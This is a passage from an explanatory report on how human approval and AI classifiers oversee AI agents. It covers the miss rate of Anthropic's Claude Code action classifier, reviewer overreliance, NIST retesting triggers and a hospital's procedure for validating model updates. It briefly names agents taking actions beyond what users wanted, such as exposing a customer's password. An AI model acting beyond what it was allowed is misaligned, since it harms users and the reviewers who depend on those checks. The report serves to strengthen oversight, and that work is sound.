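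These figures are invented, and the result depends on the filter. If the filter passes only a third of the harmful requests to human reviewers, about 27% of harmful requests are stopped, slightly worse than before. In general, fewer approvals are safer only if the new r × h is higher than the old one.

Anthropic's March report described a filter of this kind, an AI classifier that decides which actions Claude Code may take without asking. It missed 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted. People approve 93% of requests when asked, but that rate doesn't show how many such actions they catch, so these figures aren't enough to tell whether the classifier is better than asking the user.

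Mitchell and colleagues recommend treating a reviewer's attention as scarce. An organisation would specify what an agent may do alone and use software to check anything that needs no judgement. The agent would finish a logical unit of work, then show the reviewer all the related changes together. Before a consequential action, it would have to stop for explicit verification, and it might offer the reviewer several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject.

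The main objection to requiring approval only for listed actions is that nobody can list every dangerous action in advance. An agent that may edit files freely but needs permission to send email could still put a customer's password in a public file. Limiting what the agent can access is therefore a better first defence than listing actions that need approval. If the agent works on a copy of the data and cannot access passwords, many harmful actions become impossible, and the reviewer can concentrate on the few that remain.

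Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike designs that reduce overreliance, which makes user satisfaction a bad target when designing an approval screen. They also suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise when an agent's work gets more complex. They acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge employees' performance.

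### When to test again

NIST recommends checking safety and security controls after fine-tuning a model (MS-2.7-008). It also recommends reassessing a model's risks when an organisation adds *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which the system looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the question, or uses an outside model for something that initial testing did not evaluate (MG-3.1-003). Because some problems may not appear in a controlled test, NIST also recommends evaluation in real-world scenarios (MS-4.2-002).

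All of these actions concern the model or its use. None of them covers a shorter reading time, a new confidence threshold or a button that approves twenty drafts at once, so a deployer has to add such changes to its own list of triggers.

Chatrath and colleagues offer a useful way to limit how much of an evaluation an organisation must repeat after a change. If it changes only its reliability target or its estimate of what review costs, it can recalculate from existing results. If it changes its definition of success, it can mark the stored outputs again, provided the log contains everything the new definition requires. If the model, its tools or the kind of cases changes materially, it has to run the system again. The table extends this approach to changes in human review.

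| Change | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| Tolerated error rate or cost of review | Nothing; recalculate from existing results |
| Definition of a major error | Stored drafts, which experts mark again |
| Confidence threshold or rule for automatic approval | The share of errors that reach a reviewer, and the catch rate for the drafts that reviewers now see |
| Reading time, targets, batch size, screen design or reviewers | Catch rate and false override rate |
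| Fine-tuning, compression, a new model version, new standing instructions or new document sources | Error rate, the share of errors that reach a reviewer, catch rate and false override rate |
| A new use | All of these, after a new entry in the risk record |

For a change to the drafting tool's model, the hospital could proceed as follows:

1. Save a baseline while the old version is still running. It consists of a fixed set of inputs, the old drafts, the experts' marks, the reviewers' results and the conditions under which they worked.
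2. Decide in advance how much worse each measure may get.
3. Run the new version on the same inputs. Experts who don't know which version wrote a draft mark the errors and sort them into those that disappeared, those that stayed and those that are new.
4. Plant errors that resemble the new ones in normal work, and measure the catch rate again.
5. If doctors no longer review every draft, have experts check a sample of those that skip review.
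6. Calculate the residual error rate for both versions, with a separate figure for errors that could kill or seriously injure a patient.
7. Try the new version in one clinic, with the old one ready to return, before it goes to the others.

The hospital has to keep its marking method the same throughout. Singh found that changing the rule for extracting a model's final answer from its text raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 23% to 57%, even though the text was identical.

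A test that finds no significant difference doesn't prove that two versions are equally good, because a small test would rarely find one. To show that their error rates differ by less than a margin m, the hospital needs roughly

n = 6.18 × d ÷ m²

drafts, where d is the share of drafts that one version gets right and the other wrong. The formula assumes that the true error rates are equal and gives an 80% chance of showing it. If d is 8% and the margin is two percentage points, the hospital needs about 1,240 drafts. For a margin of one point it needs four times as many. In Singh's audit of 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original, not one had stated a margin in advance.

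Detecting a change in the catch rate also takes a large test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 60%, the hospital would need about 350 planted errors before the update and 350 after it, which few hospitals could manage for every update. A hospital with a smaller test should keep full review and the old reading time until it has more evidence, because cuts to these are the most likely to do harm.

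If the new version fails and the hospital adjusts the confidence threshold, Chatrath and colleagues require the hospital to retest with new cases. A threshold adjusted until the system passes on the original test cases may suit only those cases.

Providers' updates are harder to control. The hospital can't stop a provider from releasing a new model, but its contract can require notice and a period in which the old version stays available. It can also run the same 50 inputs every week and look for sudden changes in the drafts, in case the provider changes something unannounced. Since a model can give different answers to the same input, the hospital first needs to know how much the drafts vary in an ordinary week. If an update arrives before the hospital has tested it, doctors should go back to reviewing every draft, or write their own notes if they don't have time for that.

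Someone must also have the authority to refuse a release or a later change. In MS-2.3-003, NIST recommends sharing pre-deployment test results with people such as those who can approve a release. In the hospital's risk record, that person is the medical director, who can already suspend the tool without asking anyone. The medical director should also decide on changes that look purely administrative, such as a shorter reading time. The manager whose budget benefits from the change should not make the decision.

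The medical director should be able to delay a release even when every measure is within its limit. Before OpenAI's April 2025 update, the metrics looked good but some of the expert testers were uneasy. If several doctors say that the new drafts feel wrong but can't explain why, the hospital could wait a week and have experts examine those drafts.
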